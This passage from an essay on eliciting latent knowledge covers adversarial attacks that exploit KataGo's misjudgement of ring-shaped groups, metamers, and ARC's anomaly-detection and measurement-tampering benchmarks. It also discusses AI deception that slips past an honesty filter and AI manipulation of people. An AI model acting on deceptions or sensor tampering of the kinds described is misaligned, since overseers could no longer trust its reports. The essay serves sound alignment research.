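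To avoid the mistake, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. A commenter in the same discussion notes that programmers make a similar error when they write a procedure for branching structures and forget to check for loops. A procedure without the check uses less memory and is easier to write. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in under 0.1% of games, so the network had little to gain from learning the more complicated method.

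Wu is over 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right, at least in attributing the misjudgement to the network's design and the shortage of examples. A reader doubted that the explanation was complete, because KataGo handles other problems with surrounded groups. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports the explanation. When he edited a troublesome position to break the ring but kept the inner stones surrounded, the misjudgement consistently went away.

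In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026, Wu describes another rule that fails on rings. An eye is an empty point inside a group, and a group with two real eyes is safe. As a rough rule, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But in a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group that loops back on itself survives with two eyes that both look false by this rule. Human players also get this wrong at first, but they usually understand once someone explains it.

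Both of Wu's examples are rules that a person might use. A network that counted liberties by passing totals along a chain would not have an alien concept of safety, and anyone could follow its reasoning for an ordinary group. One commenter nevertheless saw the flaw as substantial evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Near-human concepts are easy to explain after the fact, but nobody seems to have predicted this one.

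### The repairs

From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from positions in which an opponent was already carrying out the ring attack. Nobody had to label these games, because the rules of Go determine the correct result of every game. The owner of the SmartVault has no equivalent source of correct answers. By May 2023, a newer KataGo with only 32 visits won all 50 of its test games against the original adversary.

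Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. After 1,155 more GPU-days of training, its win rate rose to 47% at 4,096 visits, and it won 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried harder to remove the weakness. They attacked later versions of KataGo with more than twice as much training on rings. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. They built another player using a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. If Wu's explanation about passing counts between neighbours were complete, this player should have been much safer.

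The table gives the adversaries' results from both studies. The searches differ in size, so the rows do not rank the defences.

| Player under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo after the first repair, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
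| Transformer player | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer player was about as strong as the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it beat professionals in two games out of three. Its 78% loss rate is good evidence that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that only plays opponents with the same strength and reasoning may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. The part of Wu's explanation about scarce examples fits the transformer result quite well, since that player also learned from its own games.

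In all nine rounds, the adversaries attacked rings that differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and can defend against every version with about equal ease. KataGo usually learned to beat the latest version but still lost to the next. This suggests that it was learning to recognize dangerous rings one family at a time, without learning the general concept.

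Another adversary found a part of the disagreement set that nobody had been looking for, a blind spot unrelated to rings. It arranged the board so that KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones, then could not capture a stone in return because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This worked in 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, and less often when KataGo searched more.

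In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. But there are too many combinations of liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups for extra examples to cover, and it still misjudges some arrangements. He considers the underlying problem unsolved.

KataGo has continued to improve in other respects. Its training page lists new software in 2025 and a "very strong large model" in April 2026. The ratings on that page come from games between KataGo's own networks, so they provide little evidence about a weakness the networks might share. KataGo has also released networks based on transformers. According to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to attack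 them with rings, and the 2024 result is a reason not to assume that the new design fixes the problem.

### Was there anything to elicit?

If someone had attached a perfect direct translator to KataGo ten moves before a capture and asked whether the ring was safe, the answer would have been "yes", as far as anyone can tell. KataGo left the ring undefended and estimated that it was winning, as a program would if its network had misjudged the position. There was no sign that the network represented the danger, so a method for making KataGo more honest would not have helped.

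The Go case differs from the story of the replica diamond because the wrong concept seems to have made the program's predictions wrong. Such errors lead to lost games, so training can correct them once positions that expose them appear. In the diamond story, the predictor may track both stones perfectly and still count the replica as "my diamond". That mistake doesn't make its forecasts of the camera's picture any worse, so there is no prediction error for training to correct.

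KataGo had the information needed to count the ring's liberties, because its input included the whole board, but so does a person who misreads the board. A few lines of code could count the liberties correctly, but the code would be computing the answer from the board, not reading it from KataGo's beliefs. When a model lacks the human concept, as here, someone still has to derive the answer.

Wang and colleagues found more suggestive evidence inside the network. They compared its activations for two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. Training on rings changed the same channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did, so the network was representing something connected with the ring. But if Wu is right, those channels may hold the inflated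 count itself, and a probe would then read the wrong count. The probe might still be useful as a warning that the count was unreliable.

More search also helped KataGo evaluate decisive positions more accurately, because the search could reach the capture itself, where the rules, rather than the network's estimate, determine the result. Planning in the vault has no such safeguard if the reporter's output is the final score. A longer search would just find more reliable ways of satisfying *m*, and any simulated plan that ended with a replica on the pedestal would still count as success.

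### Inputs that match inside the network

A search for disagreements can use an opponent, as in Go, or the network's own responses. A model metamer is an image or sound built to match the internal activations that a network produces for some natural image or sound. To make one from a photograph of a cat, a researcher can start with noise and repeatedly adjust it until the activations at a chosen layer are nearly the same as the photograph's. Everything the network computes after that layer is then nearly the same too, including the label "cat".

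People often cannot recognise metamers made from a network's later layers. Such a network may label almost every ordinary photograph as a person would, and also give the label "cat" to something that looks like static. A probe on the layer used to make that metamer, or on any later layer, could not reliably distinguish it from the cat photograph it was made to match, because the probe's input would be practically the same for both. If two situations in the vault matched in this way and only one contained the diamond, no reporter reading from that layer could answer correctly in both.

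Metamers show that a system can agree with people on natural images and still disagree with them very strongly on other images. They provide little evidence about how often a system would encounter such images, since cameras don't normally produce metamers and building them takes considerable effort.

### How much optimization a concept has to withstand

Carlsmith thinks this last point applies to AI safety much more widely. In his essay of November 2025, he compares sorting unfamiliar photographs into cats and non-cats with making the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat may work well for sorting but fail badly for making the image, because that task searches directly for whatever the concept rates highest. Image classifiers are reliable enough for many practical uses even though they are known to fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause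 errors.

Carlsmith wants AIs to use honesty as a filter, the way a sorter uses "cat", and then choose on other grounds among the actions that pass. He imagines two people, Bob and Sally, who agree about honesty in everyday life but disagree about some bizarre hypothetical cases. If we trust Sally in some unusual situation, a slight difference between her concept and Bob's is not much reason, on its own, to expect him to lie there.

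Carlsmith concedes that optimization can also exploit errors in a filter. An AI that has to make money without lying will do better, other things equal, if it finds a profitable deception that its concept of lying doesn't cover. The more ways it has to get what it wants, the more likely it is that the filter wrongly allows some of them. But he argues that even optimizing directly for a concept need not lead to disaster. The action that best fits a slightly inhuman concept of honesty may be strange, but there is no particular reason for it to involve seizing power. He has not yet seen an argument, comparable to those about long-term goals, that small errors in such limits usually lead to catastrophe.

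The selection arithmetic supports part of this reply. Suppose the money-making AI considers 1,000 plans that pass its honesty filter, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a deception that the filter missed. If these deceptions are no more profitable than honest plans, the AI will choose one 0.1% of the time. If they are always the most profitable, it will choose one 63% of the time, the same as if it were maximizing the faulty concept. Using a concept as a limit is therefore safer when the AI gains nothing by breaking the limit, but people mostly impose limits where there is something to gain by breaking them.

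By the same reasoning, how the owner uses a reporter's answers matters, even if the reporter itself stays the same. An owner who asks about one plan, drawn up for unrelated reasons, puts little optimization pressure on the reporter's concept. An owner who has the SmartVault generate 10,000 plans and discards every plan that gets a "no" is using the concept as a filter, and the danger depends on whether letting the thief go is easier than stopping him. If the vault picks the plan with the most confident "yes", the reporter's errors directly affect the ranking.

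KataGo's first few years fit Carlsmith's view well. Its concept of safety held up under all the optimization anyone had applied to it by then, which was millions of games of self-play and heavy use by professionals. A player who only wants advice about ordinary positions can still rely on it.

The attack fits his view less well. KataGo was judging positions that its opponent had helped to create, which is closer to sorting cats than to drawing the perfect one. The opponent did the searching, and the attack took only 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. So a system's designer doesn't fully control how much optimization its concepts have to withstand. The SmartVault, for example, is meant to stop thieves, who would have good reason to look for anything it mistakes for a diamond.

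Still, the amount of optimization matters. One version of KataGo went through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new adversary, trained with under 5% of the compute used to train that version, won 81% of games against it when KataGo searched with 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Another adversary, trained with 26% of that compute, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

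## Does the human concept settle unfamiliar cases?

When KataGo misjudged a ring-shaped group, its opponent proved the mistake by capturing the ring. Few concepts have rules that decide every case, as Go does. A model's answer can be wrong only if the human concept settles the case, and the stranger the case, the less safely we can assume that it does. The fourth premise is that in some cases where the two concepts differ, the human answer is settled and matters. This premise could fail if human concepts settle fewer cases than people think, as some philosophers have argued.

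### Waismann's cat

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined someone who says there is a cat next door, then goes in, sees it and strokes it. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this is an extraordinary cat or a member of a new species.

A word has what Waismann called open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019, *Open Texture and Analyticity*). This means that the human concept *h*(*x*) has no value for some possible cases *x*, even when people know everything about *x*.

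Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can make it precise by agreeing, for example, to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. With open texture, nobody knows in advance where a definition will need repair. The word "mother" caused little trouble while the same woman produced the egg, carried the child and (adoption aside) raised it. Once medicine separated these roles, people could decide which woman the word meant, let it have several meanings, or coin terms such as "gestational mother". Each of these adds something to the concept. If a model had confidently classified one woman as the mother before anyone had made that choice, its answer would not have reflected a fact that people had missed.

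Many philosophers make an exception for natural kinds, such as gold. On their view, "gold" refers to whatever underlying nature the samples share, which turned out to be an atomic number, so science will decide the doubtful cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this but point out that people also classify things for other purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. The exception may cover "Is this stone a diamond?", which a crystallographer can answer. It helps less with "Is this *my* diamond?", because a stone's chemistry doesn't show who owned it.

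Waismann's thesis is only that open cases are possible. It does not imply that any particular new case is open, although his wording can suggest this. In a passage that Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann says that we cannot completely foresee the conditions in which we will use a term. But people can fail to foresee a case and still know exactly what to say when they meet it. For example, an owner who had never thought about replicas would not need to revise the concept of "my diamond" to see that a thief had taken the diamond. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge.

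### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to raise a different problem. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims predict different colours for emeralds first examined after *t*.

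"Grue" is a near-human version of "green". Its disagreement set contains every green or blue thing that nobody examines before *t*. Goodman's puzzle supports the second premise, because it shows that a finite set of examples does not determine which concept a learner should apply to new cases. It does not weaken the fourth premise, because it is clear whether "green" applies to an emerald dug up after *t*.

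Someone who grew up using "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, green otherwise) would need a date to define "green", so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Goodman instead favored "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have a long record of making predictions with it. A model trained on human writing has access to much of that record, which is some reason to expect it to learn "green". Concepts that people have only just begun to need have no such record.

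Saul Kripke's puzzle, which he drew from Wittgenstein, goes further and asks what makes it true that a person had one concept rather than another. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, sets out the rival function, called quus:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose you are asked for 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because by "+" you always meant quus, a function that matches addition on every sum you have done before but gives 5 for 68 and 57. You never gave yourself an instruction about those two numbers that would prove the sceptic wrong. Kripke argues that your disposition to answer 125 doesn't help either, because your dispositions are finite (some numbers are too long for you to add in a lifetime) and you are also disposed to make mistakes. According to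 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what the speaker means.

If the sceptic is right, the fourth premise fails, but the people who labelled "the diamond is on its pedestal" also meant nothing definite by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes Paul Boghossian's observation that the argument applies to anything with content, whether mental or not. That would include a network's representations, so the puzzle gives no reason to think that human concepts are less definite than a model's. People and models would still give different answers about the replica, but there would be no basis for calling the human answer correct.

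According to *Rule Following*, Kripke's solution is to accept that there is no such fact and appeal instead to a shared practice of treating one another as meaning one thing or another. The answer 125 is then correct because the practice supports it. On this account, how settled a new case is depends on how far an existing practice covers it. The practice of arithmetic covers sums nobody has done before, but people have hardly any practice with, say, copied minds.

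### Do our values decide how concepts grow?

One attraction of eliciting latent knowledge is that the model doesn't have to learn human values. It answers factual questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and people use their own values to decide what to do. Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, argues that values come back in anyway. The post grew out of conversations with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

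1. In sufficiently new situations, people revise their concepts.
2. How they revise them depends on their values.
3. A training set of purely objective questions does not represent those values.
4. So a model cannot learn from that training set how our concepts extend to situations far outside it.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* illustrates the argument with a paragliding event. The organisers kept track of which pilots had licences. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. The organisers could have adjusted their categories in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their goals.

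This is good evidence that people choose new concepts partly for practical reasons. But the answer to "Does this pilot have a local licence?" was still clearly no. The organisers had to decide how to treat the pilot, and a truthful reporter could have given them the facts without predicting that decision. Similarly, the secret replica does not make the owner revise anything. The argument applies only where current concepts give no answer, or where people would want to replace them.

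A comment on the same page describes a harder case. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a pet dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would work, but the dog could not digest any food on Earth and would starve. Doing the same to a diamond would not bother its owner. To extend "healthy" and "in the vault" safely, a system would have to know that mirroring matters for dogs and not for diamonds, which depends on what we want from each. I think the dog case still has a fairly settled answer, because hardly anyone who knew the facts would call the plan good for the dog's health. But a reporter may need to know a lot about human purposes to find that answer.

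That makes the third step the weakest. Even narrow training data carries some information about purposes. One commenter noted that if every pilot in the data has both a licence and experience, or has neither, a system could notice the pattern and decline to judge a pilot who has only one. A language model also learns from far more than the reporter's training set, including a great deal of text about what people want from dogs, diamonds and licences. The argument is much stronger against a reporter that can learn about people only from its labelled answers. A pretrained model may have learned how we would extend a concept, but the labels still would not make it answer accordingly.

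*Implications of automated ontology identification* also argues that a safe reporter would need an implausible amount of knowledge. Suppose a training method always produces a reporter that never gives a false "yes" and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case people can't label. We could add the new cases to the training set, train again and repeat. If every round succeeded, the process could end with a reporter that answered every case correctly, including cases where people would have to revise their concepts. The paper argues that stopping earlier would not avoid the difficulty, because knowing where to stop also requires knowing our values. It acknowledges that this is not a formal proof of impossibility.

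Its commenters found several weak points. Repeating the process cannot create information, so if it did reach every case, the original data and assumptions must already have contained enough information to do so. Small errors also accumulate. If each round adds one case, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of mislabeling it, the chance that 5,000 rounds add no false label is only about 0.7%. Another commenter pointed out that the argument starts with cases that have objective answers but draws its puzzling conclusion from cases that do not.

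The most useful objection is that a reporter could answer "ambiguous". A planner that required a clear "yes" could then search for plans that keep the diamond safe in the ordinary way, and nobody would have to decide whether a diamond taken apart and reassembled is still the same one. This works only if the reporter correctly identifies unclear cases. If it answers "yes" to even a few of them, a hard search may find those plans, so it is safer for the reporter to answer "ambiguous" too often than too rarely, and for the owner to treat that answer as "no".

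### Schmonesty and human-like philosophy

Carlsmith thinks extending concepts to new cases is a large part of what philosophers do. They propose a general account of a concept such as knowledge, test it on odd examples, and adjust the account or their intuitions until the two fit reasonably well. The result may change existing practice as well as extend it. For example, someone who thought eating meat was fine may conclude that it is wrong.

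There may be no objectively correct way to do this. Different ways of refining the same starting values could lead to different answers about, for example, whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. We might still care which way an AI uses, simply because one of them is ours. Carlsmith therefore wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, the kind people would endorse on reflection. He thinks teaching it may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics. He acknowledges that people differ in how they reflect, so someone has to decide whose method an AI should follow.

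This complicates the definition of *h* as the verdict people would give if they knew all the relevant facts. Informed people would judge some cases at once, but they would have to reflect on others, and their verdict might depend on how they reflected. Carlsmith suspects that when science changes our picture of the world, there may be no true answer even about whether some concepts still apply. Whether they do may depend partly on whether we are inclined to keep them.

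He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do human-like philosophy, because they will be good at predicting what people would conclude. The difficulty is getting them to use this ability, as it is with a reporter that holds both *h* and *m*.

Carlsmith doesn't think the match has to be exact. An AI that starts with "schmonesty" and extends it by "schmilosophy", a slightly inhuman way of reflecting, may still behave honestly in the cases that matter. But Carlsmith cautions that the cases that need the most careful philosophy also tend to be the ones where small differences between honesty and schmonesty change the answer.

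### Why manipulation is the hard case

Carlsmith suggests that unclear cases often matter less. This seems right for, say, a self-replicating pattern in a computer program, since whatever makes it doubtful that the pattern is alive probably also makes it matter less to someone who values life. His main exception is manipulation. He thinks systematic manipulation of people by AIs could be an existential catastrophe, yet we have a poor understanding of what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it's unclear whether emotional rhetoric does.

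Existing practice doesn't help much, because a very capable AI would be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers. Even a well-meaning AI might find that almost everything it could say would steer its listener in ways it could foresee. Carlsmith gives three reasons why it might not be able to ask people where the line is:

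- The interaction may be too complicated for a person to understand, for instance if it involves a million bots.
- There may be no time to ask.
- Asking may itself be a form of influence. The AI may know that one way of putting the question will get the answer "yes" and another will get "no".

The last reason is the most troubling for anyone who wants to define the human verdict. If people's answer depends on the order and tone in which they hear the relevant facts, telling them all the facts does not produce a single answer. People also can't easily postpone the problem. They could wait for better AIs to help them write rules for settling space, but the AIs that help with that research will already be able to manipulate them.

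### Asking only narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues try to avoid most of these difficulties through narrow elicitation, which limits the reporter to questions with a clear answer. These usually include "Did anyone tamper with the camera?" but not "Is this a good future?"

Their main method is to ask what caused an observation. Suppose a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If someone secretly swapped it for an identical chair, the explanation "nothing happened to it" is plainly false. If someone replaced it one tiny piece at a time during that minute, people might argue about whether it is still the same chair, but that explanation would be just as false. The same question works for the diamond whose atoms someone replaces over many years.

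They take a similar approach to a strawberry that an AI makes from scratch. There may be no answer to whether it is "really" a strawberry, but there usually is one to whether someone picked it from a plant. If the plant is in doubt, the questioner can ask about the seed it grew from, and keep going back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange.

They also consider people who believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, a reporter speaking these people's language should probably say that miasma was present, since the virus produces the pattern they use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the reporter should say there was no miasma. Christiano and colleagues don't rely much on such a fuzzy example, but it suggests that a concept can apply clearly in some cases even when the theory behind it is wrong.

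The AI keeps people safe and leaves harder questions to them. A person today judges only events over roughly the next day and chooses which possible future self to trust with later decisions. That self, who may be wiser, then chooses another, and so on. The AI does not need to classify borderline cases of being alive or healthy, because if it is unclear whether people are alive, something has already gone wrong.

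Manipulation threatens this plan because it corrupts the people who are supposed to decide later. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that narrow elicitation won't generally detect manipulation. In their example, a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advert. Five years later, someone who saw it decides to devote their time to making paperclips, and nothing looks wrong with their reasoning at any stage.

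Christiano and colleagues suggest a defence that compares the person's conclusion with those they would have reached after watching other adverts they would have been equally happy to watch, so it does not need a definition of manipulation. If the person would think paperclips a poor use of a life in almost all of those alternatives, the conclusion they actually reached is suspect. But sometimes the unusual outcome is the better one. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, averaging over them would make madness look like the proper result of reflection, so Christiano and colleagues add a preference for the conditions people are adapted to. They describe the approach as their best guess, and they are unsure whether a model could answer the questions about alternatives. The approach also seems likely to miss any influence that is present in nearly all of the alternatives,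 such as a slant shared by every chatbot a person might have used.

### Four cases

People's judgments are much more settled in some unfamiliar cases than in others. Where they are unsettled, a narrower question often has an answer.

| Case | Is the human verdict settled? | A narrower question |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-shaped group in Go | Yes, by the rules | Can the opponent capture it? |
| Secret swap for a replica diamond | Yes, by what the owner already means | Did anyone remove the original stone? |
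| Digital copy of a person | No, if the question is whether it is the same person | Is the original body still alive? |
| New forms of persuasion | Only in extreme cases | Did the system say anything it believed to be false? |

The Go group has a settled status even in positions that every expert would misjudge. Whether a replica counts as the diamond depends on the owner's purposes, which the owner had before the theft. Someone who only wanted a hard stone for cutting glass might count a replica as just as good, and then the model's concept would match theirs. But an owner who wants their own stone back has lost it. These examples are enough to support the fourth premise, which requires only that some cases be both settled and important.

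The digital copy is closer to Waismann's cat. Suppose a hospital scans a dying woman's brain and runs the scan on a computer, and her family asks whether she is still alive. People ordinarily assume that each person has one body and one continuous life, and nobody has had to decide what to say when a life might continue outside its body. The answer matters more here than it did for the self-replicating pattern, because it could affect whether switching off the machine is a killing. A reporter could truthfully tell the family when her body died, when the program started and how closely it behaves like her. But answering only "yes" would make the decision for them and present it as a fact.

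Even true answers to narrow questions may not settle whether persuasion was manipulative. A system could try thousands of accurate messages on a simulation of a voter and send the one most likely to change her vote. A truthful reporter could tell her how the system chose the message and that every word of it was true. She would still have to decide whether the system had manipulated her, and the reporter's wording might affect her decision.

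## Methods for finding and narrowing the gap

The owner's judgment of a secret swap is settled, so one correctly labelled example would rule out the replica concept. But people may not think to label one until a thief has made the swap. Researchers have tried to find such cases in advance, detect them as they arise, and train models whose concepts are less likely to differ from ours.

### Several candidate concepts and one question

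Ordinary training returns only one of the many networks that would fit the labels. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network to give several answers and then work out which to keep:

1. Collect labelled cases, plus some unlabelled cases from the new situation.
2. Give the network several "heads", which each make their own prediction from the same internal features, and train every head to fit the labels.
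3. During the same training, penalise heads whose predictions on the unlabelled cases carry information about each other.
4. Find the unlabelled cases on which the heads differ most, ask a person to label a few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, one head of a model may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. The label for a single picture of a cow in the desert shows which head learned the animal.

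The penalty in step 3 is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is the number of bits that knowing one prediction provides about the other. Rewarding disagreement alone would work less well, because one head could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite answers on the new cases.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds. In training, waterbirds always appeared over water and land birds over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the method was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. With four labels from the new situation, it beat two other methods that used 128 labels. It did less well on a standard dataset of celebrity faces. Its accuracy on the hardest group there was 55.0%, while another method, tuned with extra labels, reached 81.1%.

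Suppose the owner of the vault has 100 unlabelled cases and a reporter with two heads. One head has learned *h* ("my diamond is in the vault") and the other has learned *m* ("a stone with this make-up is in the vault").

| What happens | Cases | Head using *h* | Head using *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | 40 | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves the pedestal empty | 40 | no | no |
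| A thief swaps it for a perfect replica | 20 | no | yes |

The heads differ on 20 cases, and the owner needs to judge only one of those cases. Asked "A thief took your diamond and left an exact copy. Is your diamond in the vault?", the owner answers "no", which rules out *m*. If the owner had picked cases at random, four out of five would have been uninformative. With more heads, each question can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates, so ten well-chosen questions could be enough to choose among 1,000 heads.

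Unlike staging thefts by hand, this method doesn't require anyone to think of the difference first. The heads' disagreement reveals it, and the owner only has to judge the case. But the owner must know what happened. Someone who saw only the video of a secret swap would answer "yes", and the method would then keep *m*. Any case on which the heads disagree will work, so it is safest to ask about one that people can easily investigate, such as a swap in full view.

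The method also fails if no head learns *h*, and the penalty does not guarantee that one will. Two copies of *m* would share 0.97 bits of information on these 100 cases, while *h* and *m* share 0.42. But two heads that each accepted a different, arbitrary half of the swaps would share only 0.28, and so incur a smaller penalty than *h* and *m*. The method therefore depends on meaningful concepts being easier for the network to learn than arbitrary ones. That is plausible for animals and backgrounds, but less certain for who owns a stone.

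### Concept extrapolation

Franklin and colleagues use "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried it on the video game of that name. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere.

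An ordinarily trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. Always moving right got it in 55.50%, so the agent had apparently learned to go right and avoid obstacles on the way. Armstrong and colleagues then let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without reward. Their algorithm compared what the agent saw there with the training data and produced two candidate goals. It can show a person one typical picture of success for each, and the person's choice between them is the only new information about the goal. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it arrives at the right two candidates.

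An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, without ever receiving the person's answer, still got the coin in 65.42% of levels. The owner of the vault could be similarly cautious by accepting a plan only if every candidate concept gives "yes". *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform* suggests a similar way to spot tampering, by training varied probes and selecting the one that predicts good results less often. Such a rule would favour *h* over *m*, since the owner's diamond always has its own make-up, but a stone with that make-up need not be the owner's. But it would also favour a concept that wrongly gives "no" whenever the diamond is dusty.

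A later paper, *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), shows a flaw in the training losses commonly used to find models that agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere. Even perfect training on such a loss may not find the greatest possible disagreement, so the paper proposes a replacement. If a search with the older losses finds little disagreement, the candidate models might still differ a great deal.

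*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a method that needs no sample from the new situation. The method blurs about 30% of the training images, trains all the heads to label the clear ones correctly, and trains them to disagree about the blurred ones. Disagreement about a later image marks it as unfamiliar. The method is for images of the Earth taken from above, where blur may be a reasonable stand-in for unfamiliar data, but blur would be a poor stand-in for a replica diamond, which looks sharp.

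These methods require a person to judge cases but not to read the network's variables, so they would also apply to a model with an alien ontology. They would probably succeed less often with such a model, because heads tend to learn whatever is easy to compute from the network's features. If getting from those features to *h* takes a very long computation, all the heads may learn something else.

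### Familiar answers for unfamiliar reasons

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to catch the swap without first teaching the system what counts as the owner's diamond. (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge.) The plan is roughly this:

1. Gather cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there.
2. Find an explanation, π, of how the predictor's weights produce that appearance in those cases.
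3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for a new plan, check whether π accounts for the forecast.
4. If it doesn't, treat the plan as suspect.

ARC considers a replica that matches the diamond down to the position of every atom. Normally, the picture stays the same because a stone's atoms stay in place when small forces disturb them. A swap is an enormous disturbance that somebody has designed to leave the picture unchanged. The normal explanation then fails, even though *m* is true before and after the swap. The check works because it depends on how the forecast came about, whereas *m* depends only on the stone's current state.

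Unusual but harmless events would fail the check too. If the owner takes the diamond away for cleaning and brings it back, the picture no longer stays the same for the usual reason. People would have to investigate the flagged plans, using their own concept of "my diamond", or reject them all and lose some good ones.

Of these methods, this one seems best suited to an alien ontology. The explanation refers to the predictor's weights, so nobody has to translate the predictor's variables. ARC explicitly includes the case of a predictor that models photons and atoms, in which object permanence is a complicated consequence of physics. But ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" when it proposed the method, and it expected explanations to be hard to find.

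ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes how the method could fail even with a good definition. The Fermat test for whether a number *n* is prime picks a smaller number *a* and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so does 561 for every choice of *a*, even though it isn't prime (561 = 3 × 11 × 17). It passes by coincidence, because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561. Such numbers are called Carmichael numbers, and there are only 43 below a million, compared with 78,498 primes.

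"Passes the Fermat test for every *a*" is therefore a near-human version of "is prime", and the Carmichael numbers are its disagreement set. Someone searching for a large number that passes the test and has some property rare among primes could easily end up with a Carmichael number. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons, but a system that had learned only the Fermat test would have no obvious way to tell them apart. Mathematicians had no fast test that distinguished them until the 1970s.

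The essay gives about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. One fallback is to make fooling the sensors harder than doing the job properly.

### Tests of anomaly detection

Experiments so far have used much cruder tools than explanations. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. In each, a "protector" and a "robber" alter a list that initially contains a diamond, and three measurements then check the list for a diamond's shine, hardness and printed name. The measurements are always right in the trusted programs, but in some untrusted ones all three indicate that the diamond is there when it is gone, for instance because the program has put a hard rock in the list and rewritten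 the other two checks.

Their most successful technique assumes that failed tampering leaves evidence. They trained a model to predict the measurements, then trained a probe on its activations to separate the trusted programs from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other. Successful tampering should look similar inside the model to partly failed tampering. On programs where all three measurements were positive, the probe distinguished real diamonds from faked ones with an AUROC of 0.93.

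In another dataset, Roger and colleagues tested whether techniques could tell if code that passes its tests is really correct, and none beat the simplest baselines. Code that passes by luck leaves no trace of failed tampering. The datasets were also fixed, so the experiments did not include a search for programs that the probe would miss.

The benchmark also leaves out the replica problem. It counts the diamond as safe if the list contains any object of the type "Diamond", so the diamond would still count as safe if a robber swapped it for another such object. That definition is closer to *m* than to *h*. A high score shows that a probe can catch faked measurements, but a reporter using *m* would catch them too.

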